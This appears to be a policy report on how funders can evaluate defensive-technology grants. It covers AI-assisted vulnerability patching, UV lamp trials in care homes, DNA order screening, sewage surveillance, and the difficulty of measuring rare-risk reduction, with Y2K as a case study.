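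Companies that fix their own code have patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's security tool patched over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole project. Verifying each flaw before reporting it may also help. Cornelißen does this in a much smaller search, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. For a funder, paying people to check reports and write patches now looks like a better use of money than paying for more discoveries. Anthropic seems to agree. In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, including work on patching and on designs that prevent whole classes of attack, as TNW (2026) reported.

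It is much harder to say whether Glasswing has prevented any attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the number would have been about six. But the number would also be low if maintainers had patched the flaws before attackers could use them. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would need to compare the projects Anthropic searched with similar ones it hadn't reached yet.

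### When attackers search faster too

Attackers will also have better AI models, which could make each fix either more or less valuable. In the infusion pump example, with a 25% chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw did not change the expected number of attacks. If better models doubled that chance to 50%, reporting would prevent 10 attacks. But if they also helped criminals turn patches into exploits, so that 20 hospitals were attacked after the announcement instead of 10, reporting would prevent only 5. If the models helped criminals exploit patches but the chance of rediscovery stayed at 25%, reporting would cause 7.5 extra attacks.

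There are early signs that rediscovery is becoming more common. Anthropic's dashboard lists two flaws in dnsmasq, a small networking program, that OpenAI's security tool found independently. Garrity identified 18 of Anthropic's findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger are not evidence of rediscovery by others, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as repeats of its own findings, although VulnCheck also cites them as a sign that others were finding the flaws first.

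If different models tend to find the same flaws, Rescorla's assumption that people find them in random order no longer holds. Defenders would then have a better chance of fixing the flaws that attackers are about to find. Anthropic's ledger could help test this, because it records when Anthropic registered each finding, often long before telling the maintainers. Researchers could count how many of these flaws other people found in the meantime, which would give a newer estimate than RAND's.

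The supply of flaws may also be larger than the older studies suggested. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that a better model can find many flaws that earlier searches missed, so the estimate of 42 remaining in OpenBSD may reflect the limits of searchers in 2005 as much as the code itself. If attackers can always find another flaw, each fix only delays them. So far, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has not risen with the number published. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, similar to the two previous years.

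Funders could test whether fixes are depleting the supply of flaws by paying for a second, equally thorough search of the same code with the same model, after maintainers have fixed the flaws from the first. If the second search found far fewer flaws, criminals using that model would probably struggle to find them too. If it found just as many, the project would probably gain more from safer programming languages or stronger barriers between its parts than from another round of fixes.

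## Can grants for biological defences be tied to fewer infections or safer supply?

Coughs and fevers are common enough in care homes every winter for researchers to measure whether a device prevents them. Researchers can't measure prevented harm this way for most software fixes. Biosecurity funders also pay for tools that guard against much rarer events, such as screening DNA orders and monitoring sewage for unknown viruses. Evaluators of those tools have to rely on evidence from earlier in the results chain.

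### Ultraviolet light in Australian care homes

Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates viruses and bacteria in the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers usually put them inside an appliance that air passes through, or aim them across the top of a room. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, from 200 to 235 nanometres, and appears safe for skin and eyes within official exposure limits. Far-UVC lamps can therefore shine on a whole room while people are in it.

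A grant from the Australian government's Medical Research Future Fund paid for a randomised trial of conventional germicidal UV lamps, according to Flinders University's *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections* (2025). Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues fitted 179 appliances in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four care homes with 380 beds (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, 2025). They divided each home into two matched zones and randomly chose which would have its lamps on first. After six weeks and a two-week break, the zones swapped, so each served as its own comparison. The trial went through seven such cycles between August 2021 and November 2023.

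Residents had 248 respiratory infections in the periods with the lamps off and 227 with the lamps on. The estimated infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on (incidence rate ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09, p = 0.33), but the data are compatible with anything from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase.

The trial was too small to show whether an effect of that size is real. Shoubridge and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of infections. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction, they would have needed roughly 3,500 infections, over seven times as many as they had, and even more if infections come in outbreaks.

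An unplanned second analysis was more encouraging. It tracked the running total of infections in each condition and found 2.29 a week with the lamps on and 2.61 with them off, a reduction of 12.2% (p = 0.004). This result deserves much less weight than its p-value suggests, because it uses the same infections as the first analysis. If infections were independent events, a gap as large as the one between 248 and 227 would occur by chance about one time in three. A running total also carries a chance gap in one month into every later month, so 110 weekly totals hold far less information than 110 separate observations. The analysis adjusted for this, but perhaps not by enough.

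Even so, *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) introduces the trial to doctors by citing its "significant reduction in the cumulative incidence". The paper also equates a 9% reduction with 92 fewer infections a year per 1,000 residents, although the infection rates it reports imply about 73. A funder who read only this commentary would probably think the evidence for the lamps was conclusive.

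Staff and residents also knew when the lamps were on. The trial counted residents with symptoms even without a positive test, so staff who expected the lamps to work might have reported fewer mild coughs while the lamps were on.

### Cleaner air in a room and infections in a building

Residents also catch viruses in their bedrooms, from carers who lean over them, and from visitors, so the reduction can be as small as 9% even though germicidal light is highly effective at killing airborne viruses in laboratories. As with the infusion pumps, the overall effect is reach multiplied by efficacy. If 40% of infections happen in common rooms and the lamps prevent half of those, infections in the whole home fall by 20%. If a quarter of the residents protected this way then catch the same virus from a carer, the reduction is only 15%. But the lamps can also prevent infections outside the common rooms,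 because a resident who stays well can't infect anyone else.

Movement between zones can hide part of the benefit. Suppose the lamps would cut infections by 20% among residents who never left the treated zone. If everyone spends a quarter of their shared time in the other zone, infections fall by 15% in the treated group and 5% in the control group. If each group would have had 100 infections without the lamps, the treated group now has 85 and the control group 95, so the measured reduction is only about 11%. Shoubridge and colleagues could not rule this out, since residents and staff moved freely. Trials that assign whole homes avoid most of this problem, but they need many more homes.

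A British trial of air purifiers, which filter particles from the air instead of disinfecting it, did assign whole nursing homes. The 48 homes that received purifiers showed no evidence of fewer winter respiratory infections than the 47 that did not, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* According to its headline, purifiers work only "if they're used properly". That may be true, but a funder who wants fewer infections needs to know what happens when ordinary staff run them.

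### A far-UVC trial with one home in each treated group

Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested the newer lamps in 12 Danish care homes from November 2024 to April 2025. They counted infections that led to hospital treatment.

| Group | Homes | Residents | Infections | Rate per 10,000 resident-days | Rate ratio, adjusted for age (95% interval) |
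|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 10 | 470 | 600 | 86.2 | 1 |
| Lamps in common rooms | 1 | 76 | 12 | 10.4 | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Lamps in common rooms and bedrooms | 1 | 89 | 78 | 59.1 | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

The study cannot separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes, because each treated group had only one home and the researchers did not assign homes at random. The results are also implausible if taken literally, since they would mean that lamps in common rooms prevented 88% of these infections and that adding lamps in bedrooms undid most of the benefit. Kristensen and colleagues say this pattern points to bias, chance or both. The home with the 88% reduction had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms every day, which only one of the ten usual-care homes did. The count also included urinary tract infections, many of which come from a resident's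 own bacteria.

At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the lamps, and the team entered the trial in a public register only in April 2026, a year after it ended. The researchers call their results preliminary and recommend a randomised trial. Publishing the infection rate of each of the ten usual-care homes would be an easy check. If one of them also had a rate near 10 without any lamps, the 88% would look like ordinary variation between homes.

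Stronger trials are under way or recently finished. In France, researchers installed 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes. All the devices appear to be on, but in half of the homes hidden filters block the light, and the two groups swap after the first winter. The protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, gives April 2026 as the end of the second winter. Because nobody in the homes knows which devices work, the trial avoids the reporting problem in the Australian one. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Canadian randomised trial of far-UVC. Its result matters more to far-UVC funders than those of the other two trials, which use conventional appliances that treat only the air that reaches them.

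The Australian grant paid for a trial of an existing product, not the development of a new one. The researchers installed the appliances themselves, so the trial did not measure how many homes would buy them or keep them running for years.

### Who screens DNA orders?

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and somebody with bad intentions could try to order part of a dangerous virus the same way. Companies that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Philanthropy pays for some of the shared screening tools and standards. Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* (2026) lists two sources of support for the consortium, which works out which sequences companies should flag. They are a fee-matching grant from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and Founders Pledge's core funding for the International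 Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which also offers companies a screening tool called the Common Mechanism.

The outputs are substantial. The consortium has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide written by Sentinel Bio staff. Another non-profit, SecureDNA, offers a free system that checks orders against a database of controlled sequences without revealing the order to the database. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on more than 150,000 past orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The system recommended refusing 0.27% of them unless the customer had authorisation. It raised 30 false alarms, about one per 5,000 orders, and missed none of the controlled sequences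 in the test set. The paper, many of whose authors work for SecureDNA, estimates that servers to screen the whole world's orders would cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

These are good results for a tool, but they provide little evidence of adoption. Companies supplied old, anonymised orders for the test, which does not commit them to screening new ones. Baum and colleagues don't say how many companies use SecureDNA routinely.

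Adoption figures for screening differ widely because some count providers and others measure market share. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites IBBIS data showing publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known providers, or about 10%. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who promise to screen, have an estimated 80% of the market. Both figures can be right if a few large companies make most of the DNA. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened, but this is a rough estimate because small companies may handle many small orders. Neither the 10% nor the 80% measures how many companies use SecureDNA or the Common Mechanism, because a company can screen with commercial software or its own.

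Membership is also weak evidence of effective screening. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 companies shipped material that the testers thought screening should have stopped, including 12 of the 13 consortium members and 24 of the 25 other companies. IFP writes that experts have hotly debated the methods of one such study, but that unpublished tests also found screening inadequate across the industry. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that there is no agreed way to verify that a company screens well. Since August 2025, the US standards agency NIST has run monthly tests with IBBIS, SecureDNA and the research organisation MITRE. Regular tests can show whether screening tools are improving, but a company with a good tool may still ignore its warnings.

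### When the buyer chooses the supplier

Market share would be a fair measure of protection if dangerous orders landed on companies at random. A buyer who wants to avoid screening will not choose at random. Suppose that 90 of 100 equally large companies screen, and that screening stops 95% of dangerous orders. The share of dangerous buyers who fail then depends on what they know and what happens after a refusal:

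| Buyer's situation | Share who fail |
|---|---|
| Picks a company at random and tries once | 86% |
| Has a 50% chance of knowing a company that doesn't screen | 43% |
| Knows which companies don't screen | 0% |
| Picks at random, and after each refusal has a 50% chance of giving up or being arrested | 75% |
| Picks at random and keeps trying, with no risk of arrest | 0% in the end |

Coverage is 90% and the tool works equally well in every row, so the differences come from secrecy and from what a company does after it refuses an order. A grant that leads companies to report suspicious orders could therefore add more protection than one that improves the software, though it would not increase the number of companies that screen.

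The table also helps explain why early gains in coverage may achieve little. In the fourth row's situation, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of companies increases the share of buyers who fail by about 5.5 percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% increases it by about 13. In Sentinel Bio's own model, which also allows for deterrence and arrests, there is hardly any benefit at low coverage and rapid improvement above 50–60%. Sentinel Bio therefore wants over 80% of companies to screen by 2030. That is a much harder target than 80% of the market, which the consortium's members may already have.

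IFP's guide supports this approach with the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is useful but too favourable, because a car thief has to take whichever car is on the street, whereas a buyer can study suppliers for months, and some companies advertise their policies. The model's thresholds are also derived from assumptions, so they aren't evidence that past grants made anyone safer.

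IFP argues that public lists of companies that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. But evaluators need to know who screens, as do customers who want to reward careful companies. In December 2025, IBBIS launched a public map of providers and their screening practices, with data on over 1,000 companies in 81 countries (Pandora Report, 2025). One compromise, as with the telemetry from hospital scanners, is for an independent body to keep the names and publish only totals.

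### What would show that a grant made supply safer?

Gene synthesis companies have financial reasons not to screen orders. They bear the cost, while the benefit goes to everyone, and customers may prefer a competitor who ships faster. In one study that IFP cites, checking a customer cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 when AI did much of the work. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the cheaper check could matter to a company with thin margins. Free tools lower the cost further, but rules may have a larger effect. IFP's guide mentions a German company that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American federal research money. An evaluator who credited philanthropy for that change would probably be wrong.

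New laws will make it harder to attribute a tool's adoption to a grant. The European Union, the United States and New Zealand have all considered compulsory screening. If such a law takes effect, nearly every company in that jurisdiction will have to adopt a screening tool, and a grantee's user count could rise steeply without the grantee doing anything more. The grant might still deserve some credit, because legislators can more easily require something that is already free and tested. To claim that credit, a funder would need records from the time showing that the tool changed the legislators' minds.

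Outreach to companies is easier to evaluate. Manifund's funding proposal *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU* says that fewer than ten people worldwide do this work full-time. They could draw lots to decide which companies to approach first, as in the example of hospitals waiting for the scanner. If 20 of the first 60 companies adopted screening within a year, compared with 8 of the 60 still waiting, the outreach would have caused about 12 adoptions. With the authorities' prior agreement, an independent tester could then place harmless test orders with both groups and publish only the overall results.

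Such a study would measure protection in use, but it could not show a fall in attacks, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. A British analysis cited in IFP's guide estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Nearly all of that benefit is the modelled value of preventing pandemics, so the figure depends on how likely the analysts thought those pandemics were.

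### Early warning from sewage

Most virus tests look for one known virus at a time. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. SecureBio uses it in the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Good Ventures supported with a 2025 grant. Such a grant directly produces sequencing data. Adoption means a health agency receives warnings based on the data and has a plan for acting on them.

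The main measure of performance is how many people must be infected before the system detects an outbreak. In a hypothetical city of one million, when 10,000 people have a new virus, one in every ten million genetic fragments in the sewage comes from it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a day and needs ten from the virus to raise an alarm will typically raise one once about 1,000 people are infected. If infections double every four days and doctors would have noticed the outbreak at 16,000, the system gives 16 days' warning.

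Extra sequencing adds little warning time. Reading two billion fragments a day instead of one billion would move the alarm from 1,000 infections to 500, which is one doubling, or four days earlier. If each billion fragments costs $3,000, those four days cost the city an extra $1.1 million a year. If officials then take 14 days to confirm an alarm and decide what to do, only two of the original 16 days remain, so the next grant should probably pay for faster confirmation rather than more sequencing. False alarms can also add delay, since officials who have investigated five harmless signals may take longer over the sixth.

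Wastewater monitoring has changed public health decisions. In 2022, British health authorities found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered an extra vaccine dose to all children in the city aged one to nine, although they knew of no cases of paralysis there. But the laboratories were looking for a known virus that already had a vaccine, so the case supports targeted sewage testing much more than it supports metagenomic sequencing, where scientists have to pick out an unfamiliar virus and persuade officials that it is dangerous.

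An evaluator can test a metagenomic system without waiting for a pandemic. Each winter, the evaluator could compare when the system would have flagged influenza with when hospitals saw a rise in cases. For a stricter test, the evaluator could add computer-made sequences from an imaginary virus to the data without telling the analysts, then record how long they took to notice. If health officials took part, the evaluator could also measure how many days passed between the alarm and a decision.

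### How far the evidence can go in each case

Researchers can directly measure the effect on harm within a few winters for only one of the three tools, ultraviolet light. Measurements so far suggest that conventional lamps have a modest benefit or none, and are too weak to support any figure for far-UVC. A funder could reasonably pay for the larger trials before paying for thousands of lamps. If the lamps reduce ordinary infections, that benefit may justify the cost even without a pandemic. Their effect on a new virus would remain uncertain, because the virus might spread differently from those in the trials.

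DNA screening has no such everyday benefit. If nobody ever tries to order a dangerous virus, companies will have spent time and money on screening without preventing any harm. An evaluator can establish whether more companies refuse test orders than before, and whether a grant caused the change. But to judge how much those refusals are worth, the evaluator has to estimate how many dangerous buyers exist and how they choose suppliers.

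Sewage monitoring falls between the two. Ordinary outbreaks often test how early it gives a warning, and some warnings may be useful in a normal winter. A health agency still has to act on a warning for it to reduce infections, so a funder could make part of the next grant conditional on an agency agreeing in advance what it would do in the first week after one.

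## Why is a fall in rare, severe risk so hard to observe?

Ten years without an engineered pandemic or a nationwide cyberattack would be weak evidence that defensive tools work, because those years might well have been quiet without the tools.

### How many quiet years it takes

Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens once every 20 years on average, and a new tool halves that rate. If disasters strike independently and the yearly rate r stays constant, then

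chance of no disaster in t years = e^(−rt).

Over ten years, the chance of no disaster is 61% if the tool does nothing (r = 0.05) and 78% if it works (r = 0.025). An evaluator who starts with even odds that the tool works should be only 56% confident after ten quiet years, since 0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.61) = 0.56. If at least one disaster happened in that decade, the figure would fall only to 36%. Longer quiet periods help, but slowly:

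| Quiet years | Chance if the tool does nothing | Chance if it works | Confidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 78% | 56% |
| 20 | 37% | 61% | 62% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% | 82% |
| 118 | 0.3% | 5% | 95% |

Even if a tool works, the chance of going 118 years without a disaster is only 5%, so the evaluator will probably never see the disaster-free record needed to show that the risk fell.

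Surgeons have a similar problem with complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. By the same rule, it takes about 60 disaster-free years to rule out a rate of one disaster in 20 years, because 3/60 = 1/20. Even then, the evaluator can't tell whether the tool lowered the rate or the original estimate was too high.

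Upper limits can also mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule becomes more pessimistic when analysts combine several such probabilities, and that using it to compare measures can give incoherent results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from existing knowledge of the risk. If earlier experience is equivalent to one disaster in 20 years, ten more years without a disaster lower the estimate to one in 30 years. A funder can use that estimate, but it depends mostly on the starting point. Starting from one disaster in 100 years would give an estimate of one in 110 years.

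An evaluator can gather evidence faster by watching many sites. Watching 60 water companies with independent risks for one year provides 60 years of experience. But if they all use the same control software, one flaw could shut them down together, and watching them for a year provides little more than one year of experience with that risk.

### The dispute over the year 2000 bug

Rarity is only part of the problem, as the year 2000 computer bug (Y2K) shows. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion finding and fixing such errors, and the date change then caused few serious failures. People still disagree about what the money achieved, even though Y2K should have been easier to evaluate than a defence against attackers, because everyone knew the date in advance and there was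 no opponent who could change tactics.

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that Y2K spending had been necessary. The Australian economist Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that organisations had wasted most of it and should have fixed most systems only when they failed. Neither was neutral, since the committee had spent almost two years urging people to prepare and Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999.

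The quiet New Year was consistent with both views. People who had repaired systems took it as proof of success, while others took it as proof of waste. A column in Communications of the ACM attacked the second group as "know-nothing naysayers". Quiggin points out that this ambiguity made it safe for officials to recommend repairs, because they could always say that the repairs had worked. An official who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings and might be blamed for any failure.

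Countries that did less about Y2K are hard to use as a comparison, because they may still have made repairs and benefited from work done elsewhere. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Quiggin writes that computer failures evidently left such countries unaffected. But Italy did make repairs, spending about $97 per telephone line in 1999, half the American figure of $195, according to figures quoted by Thomas (2017) in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. Italian companies also benefited from work that others had paid for, since suppliers released patches worldwide, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out. Thomas, who had led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K business, says that better tools cut the cost of repairs from $1 or $2 per line of code to a few pennies.

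An evaluator who surveyed only the American companies that paid for this work would therefore miss some of the people it helped, and comparing the two countries would understate the benefit. Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other people's repairs, Australia could have done the same. That is a good argument against Australia's spending of an estimated A$12 billion, but it can't apply to every country, because someone had to write the patches.

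Victims also had little reason to report failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the American committee, said many people abroad were embarrassed. Some harm came to light only later. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong test results. Thomas says nobody recognised the problem until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

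Companies that suffer a cyberattack may be just as reluctant to report it. If 100 attacks succeed and victims report 20% of them, the record has 20 incidents. If a programme cuts successful attacks to 70 but also leads victims to report 40% of them, the record has 28.

Repairs were also only one of several defences. Organisations switched to manual operation, kept extra staff on standby or set their clocks back. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, an account of a conference held afterwards, lists manual operation among many explanations for the lack of disruption. Suppose 100 faults would each cause a disruption, repairs remove 80% of the faults, and standby staff prevent 70% of the disruptions from any faults that remain. The repairs prevent 80 disruptions if there are no standby staff (100 falls to 20), but only 24 if there are (30 falls to 6). If the repair team and the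 standby staff each claimed what they would have prevented alone, their claims would add up to 150 disruptions, when only 100 could have happened.

Estimates of the threat changed too. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips embedded in machinery to fail. After tests in the last months of 1999, the forecast fell to 0.001%. Anyone who judged the repairs against the earlier forecast would credit them with preventing failures that were never going to happen.

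When a risk comes from attackers, the threat can change while a tool spreads. If the tool halves the success rate of attacks but better AI models double the number of attempts, the number of successful attacks stays the same and the tool appears useless. Attackers can also switch to flaws that nobody has fixed yet or to unprotected targets, just as a buyer can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen.

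Quiggin's case is probably stronger for small firms and embedded chips, and Thomas's for large, old business systems that relied heavily on dates. Neither case shows how much of the spending was worthwhile, because hardly anyone evaluated it. Australia's official account was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. Organisations could have cheaply tested what the repairs prevented by running unrepaired copies of a few systems past midnight on isolated machines. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that it was safe to say the issue "will never be resolved".

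### Herley's argument about necessary measures

Supporters of a security measure often claim that it is necessary. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can refute such a claim.

To say that a measure is necessary for security is to say that every system that will never be breached uses it. Refuting this would take a system that lacks the measure and will never be breached. But nobody can observe that a system will never be breached, because a breach could still come tomorrow. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter password at a major online shop for 15 years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary.

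By contrast, a single breach refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient. Herley concludes that new evidence can add to the list of measures but never remove any. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies this to organisations, where security controls pile up because adding one is easy to justify and removing one is not. Following all the advice can become impossible. Herley cites a calculation that remembering 100 different random passwords of moderate strength means remembering as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

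The claim that a measure improves security is hard to disprove on its own. If users and non-users suffer equally many breaches, a supporter can reply that the measure is a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, that attackers have found an easier way in, or that attacks are too rare for a difference to show. Any of these can be true, so Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, a grantee could predict that when testers attack 50 hospitals that use the scanner and 50 that don't, they will get into at least a third fewer of the hospitals that use it. A smaller difference would show that the prediction was wrong.

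Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, consider falsification an outdated way to judge scientific claims. They recommend structured observation and explanations of how things work, which researchers evaluate in many ways. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses falsifiability to define science, but Herley declines to take a side on that. He makes the practical complaint that organisations cannot discover which security measures are a waste. A better answer to him may be that evidence comes in degrees. Years without a breach can't prove that a system is safe without a particular measure, but they gradually make it less likely that the measure matters much.

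Mathematical proof does not avoid the problem either. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot point out that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about a real system unless the two match closely. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) replies that researchers can steadily narrow this gap by finding cases where the real system breaks the guarantee.

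The most practical reply is to compare the losses of real organisations. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that do this. The two measures most consistently linked to fewer incidents were reducing the parts of a network that attackers can reach and installing patches quickly. In one study, firms that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next best measure. These results begin to provide the ranking that Herley says is missing. But they are correlations, and both of the review's authors have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose data the review includes. Insurance claims are also far more common than the disasters that worry many funders of defensive technology.

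### Controlled tests and simulated attacks

A controlled test can reveal a failure before it happens, if the system behaves in the test as it would in real use. In 1998, a Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. When the carmaker Chrysler tried the same at a factory in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Such tests are the best evidence that Y2K repairs prevented failures, because they show what unrepaired systems would have done.

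Date-related computer faults don't show how much harm would have followed. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns among the problems reported after the year 2000 date change. None caused a disaster, presumably because shutting down is the safe response to a computer fault. Tests can also make a threat look smaller. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three, or 0.4%, whereas a British government report had given a failure rate of around 5% for embedded systems in general.

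The results of a simulated attack depend on whether the testers choose their methods as real attackers would. To assess Cyber Essentials, a British set of basic security controls, researchers invented four companies and drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random. Of the 137 that could have affected the companies, the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that the real figure is probably much lower. The researchers assumed that companies install patches promptly, and real attackers do not pick vulnerabilities at random. They use only a few, presumably including many that the controls handle badly. The test orders for dangerous DNA were more realistic because they went to real companies, whose staff had to decide whether to ship them.

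### Near misses and everyday losses

Near misses are more common than disasters, and evaluators can learn from those that share the disasters' causes and get reported. On the last day of 1996, a leap-year error shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand. The warning saved millions of dollars. This is unusually clear evidence of prevention, because the failure at the first plant shows what would have happened at the second.

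A lack of near misses can also be informative. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999. Reportedly, no critical system failed that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. He was roughly right about the outcome, but the evidence was weaker than he suggests. By the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three. If the other 65% of failures were due in 2000, the expected number for that year could have been as high as 3 × 65 ÷ 35, or about 5.6.

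Minor losses are more common still, but a measure that prevents them may do little against severe ones. Multi-factor authentication requires users to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of a break-in by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven security measures across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest link to fewer insurance claims. This may be because some organisations left accounts unprotected, or because Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. Marsh also tested each measure separately, which can give spurious results. A funder who saw only the 99% figure would expect far too much from paying for multi-factor authentication across a hospital network.

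Another study in the same review found that 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom after a ransomware attack, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help restore lost files, so the difference is probably because organisations that use it are better at security in general. The same bias could make almost any defensive tool look effective.

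### Risk models and expert estimates

The accuracy of a risk model depends on its assumptions about how a disaster would unfold. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes research sponsored by computer makers which claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. Since only 20–40% of firms had properly tested recovery plans, the researchers concluded that the average firm would not survive a disaster. The sponsors stood to gain from this conclusion, because a firm with a backup site would buy two mainframes instead of one. Then, in the early 1990s, a bomb in the Bishopsgate area of London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks lost access to their data for days, but there were no reports of any firm going out of business, apparently because people improvised better than the researchers had expected.

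A model can also be far off even when each input looks reasonable. Suppose the chance of a major attack is between 0.1% and 1% a year, the damage would be between $10 billion and $100 billion, and a tool reduces the chance by between 5% and 50%. The tool's expected benefit is then anywhere from $500,000 to $500 million a year.

Expert estimates are useful if the experts know the systems and have no stake in the answer. In July 1998, Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption from Y2K and a 15% chance of lesser but still significant disruption. He gave a 60% chance of indirect effects from business failures abroad and only a 20% chance of no measurable damage, the outcome closest to what happened. He described this view as fairly typical among engineers who worked on the problem.

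One outcome can't show that the 20% estimate was wrong. But Anderson changed his mind before January 2000, after the university's departments and colleges had checked their systems. None of the bugs they found would have had a serious effect even if everyone had ignored them until then. In December 1999 he predicted that many things might break but few of the failures would matter much. A funder would do well to ask what an expert has inspected before relying on the expert's percentage.

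Funders can also score an expert's past forecasts, as Coefficient Giving does with its staff, but this works poorly for rare events. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening this year, and the true chance is 2%. There is a 40% chance that at most one happens, and the expert will then look about right.
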